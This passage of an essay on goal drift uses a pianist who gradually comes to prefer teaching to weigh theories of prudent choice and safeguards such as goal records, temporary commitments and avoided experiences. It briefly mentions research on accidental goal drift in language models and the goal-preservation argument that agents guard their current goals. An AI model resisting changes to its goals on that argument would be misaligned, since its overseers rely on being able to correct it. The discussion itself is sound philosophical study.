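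Spohn doesn't claim to know in general which changes are improvements. He observes that people tend to distrust changes forced on them from outside, accept those that come naturally, as with age, and approve of those they brought about or allowed. Drift is hard to place in these categories because the pianist allowed each new pupil but not the change in what she wanted.

This approach seems more sensible than fixed weights, because it treats getting drunk, getting older and getting an education differently. But the person makes the comparison using their present judgement. At twenty-five, the pianist might have dismissed anyone who preferred teaching as a failed performer, and at thirty-five she might think her younger self was vain. If the change in her goals also altered her idea of good judgement, Spohn's method would give her opposite answers at the two ages.

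### Changes that nobody chooses

All this advice is for someone who foresees a change or can choose whether to make it. Bricker's theory doesn't depend on foresight, since his prudent act is the one that would in fact turn out best, whether or not the person could know it. But that makes the theory more useful for assessing a life than for deciding what to do.

*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) separates deliberate goal changes from two accidental kinds. In motivation drift, an agent's preferences change, as when a person learns to like mushrooms. In representation drift, its understanding of the world changes, so the same goal leads to different behaviour. Someone who wants to protect pets may decide that cows are pets too, and start protecting them. An agent can also deliberately edit its motives, or its picture of the world, to make its goals easier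 to reach.

An agent's present goals can protect it only against deliberate changes to those goals. Herd and colleagues imagine an implant that would keep a person in ecstasy while making sure they still met their physical needs. Someone who judged the implant by their present goals would refuse it, because they would stop pursuing those goals, while someone who wanted the greatest total reward would accept it. But an agent can't refuse a change that is accidental and unforeseen. Its goals may change as a side effect of sensible decisions, such as choosing its next investment or its next pupil. Arike and colleagues looked for this kind of change in language models.

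A person can therefore reason as Omohundro and Bostrom recommend and still drift. Suppose the chance that lessons will change the pianist is 60 per cent, but she thinks it is 5 per cent. She values the teaching job at 90 − 35 × 0.05 = 88.25 and takes it over the shop job, which she values at 80. If she had used the correct figure, she would have valued teaching at 90 − 35 × 0.6 = 69 and refused it. Many people seem to underestimate how much they will change, so this mistake may be common.

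Once she has changed, the goal-preservation argument supports teaching. At thirty-five she chooses by her current goals, which give her reason to avoid anything that might revive her wish to perform. MacIntosh would agree unless she now cares about what she used to want. Bricker would still count her earlier wish if she had wanted to perform whether or not she kept wanting to. So the theories disagree most about what someone should do after their goals have drifted, when they find out that they used to want something else.

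Preventing all accidental change would also have drawbacks. Herd and colleagues point out that people come to value things that have led to rewards, such as money or truth, so they don't have to work out the consequences each time. Although such shortcuts can turn means into ends, an agent with limited time may be better off with them.

They also think these new ends can protect older values. They mention a Christian who loses their faith but still believes in helping the poor, because helping had come to matter for its own sake. If it had remained only a way of obeying God, the person would have lost their reason to help when they lost their faith. An agent that never let means become ends would avoid this kind of drift but could lose much of what it cared about when it changed its mind about the facts.

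### Guarding against drift

Written records are the mildest safeguard. Spohn mentions writing things down before we forget them, and a person could do the same with goals. The pianist at twenty-five might write down how she ranks performing and teaching, why, and what would be a good reason to change her mind, then add a new entry each year. If her liking for teaching rises by half a point a year, the change between consecutive entries may look like ordinary variation, but comparing the tenth year with the first would show a rise of about five points.

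Spohn cites a theorem, going back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, that making a free observation is always at least as good as not making it. Keeping a record of her goals is close to free, because it takes little effort and leaves every option open. But the record can mislead her if her concepts have changed. If she wrote that she wanted "to make music for people", she might read this at thirty-five as a description of teaching. Concrete entries, such as how many pupils she would give up for a season of concerts, are harder to reinterpret.

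Commitments are stronger and more expensive. Pettigrew describes someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media at one o'clock but knows that, once online, they will want to stay for thirty. They can install an app that logs them off after five minutes. As long as the app costs less than the five minutes are worth to them, installing it is better than staying offline. The pianist could sign a contract with a concert ensemble that leaves her no time for more than ten pupils.

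The app has an advantage over the contract because the person's preferences return to what they were half an hour later, so they will be glad of the limit. If the pianist's goals change for good, she may resent the contract for the rest of its term. Pettigrew objects to plans that bind people for life because he sees no reason why "the dead hand of the past" should have such a tight grip on their decisions. He also worries that binding a later self reduces that self's autonomy.

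A temporary limit would be easier to justify than a permanent one. The pianist could agree to take no more than ten pupils for two years, then review the arrangement with a friend who knew her original goals. She might still decide to teach more, but she would have to consider whether she wanted to become a teacher, which she would never have to do if she simply accepted pupils as their parents called.

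People can also avoid the experiences that would change them. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't go to the Sirens. Spohn's ex-smoker refuses a cigarette he might well enjoy because he could become addicted again. This makes sense when someone already knows what the experience would do and has good reason to think it would make them worse.

Avoiding an experience that might change an agent's goals makes less sense when the experience could also teach the agent something. In the earlier example, the pianist expected to lose 2 by teaching for a year, and to gain 1 a year afterwards from the chance of discovering that she was a born teacher. With ten years left after the trial, it is worth 10 − 2 = 8. Suppose there is also a risk that the year will make her want to teach even though teaching doesn't suit her. By her present goals, she would then lose 4 a year, or 40 in all.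 The trial is still worthwhile if that risk is below 20 per cent, so a small danger of drift isn't enough reason to avoid it.

She may not be able to tell afterwards which of these happened, because she would want to teach either way. Her friend could help by asking whether the reasons she now gives would have persuaded her before she started. Some of those reasons may be impossible to explain to anyone who hasn't taught, and her friend would have to decide how far to trust her about them.
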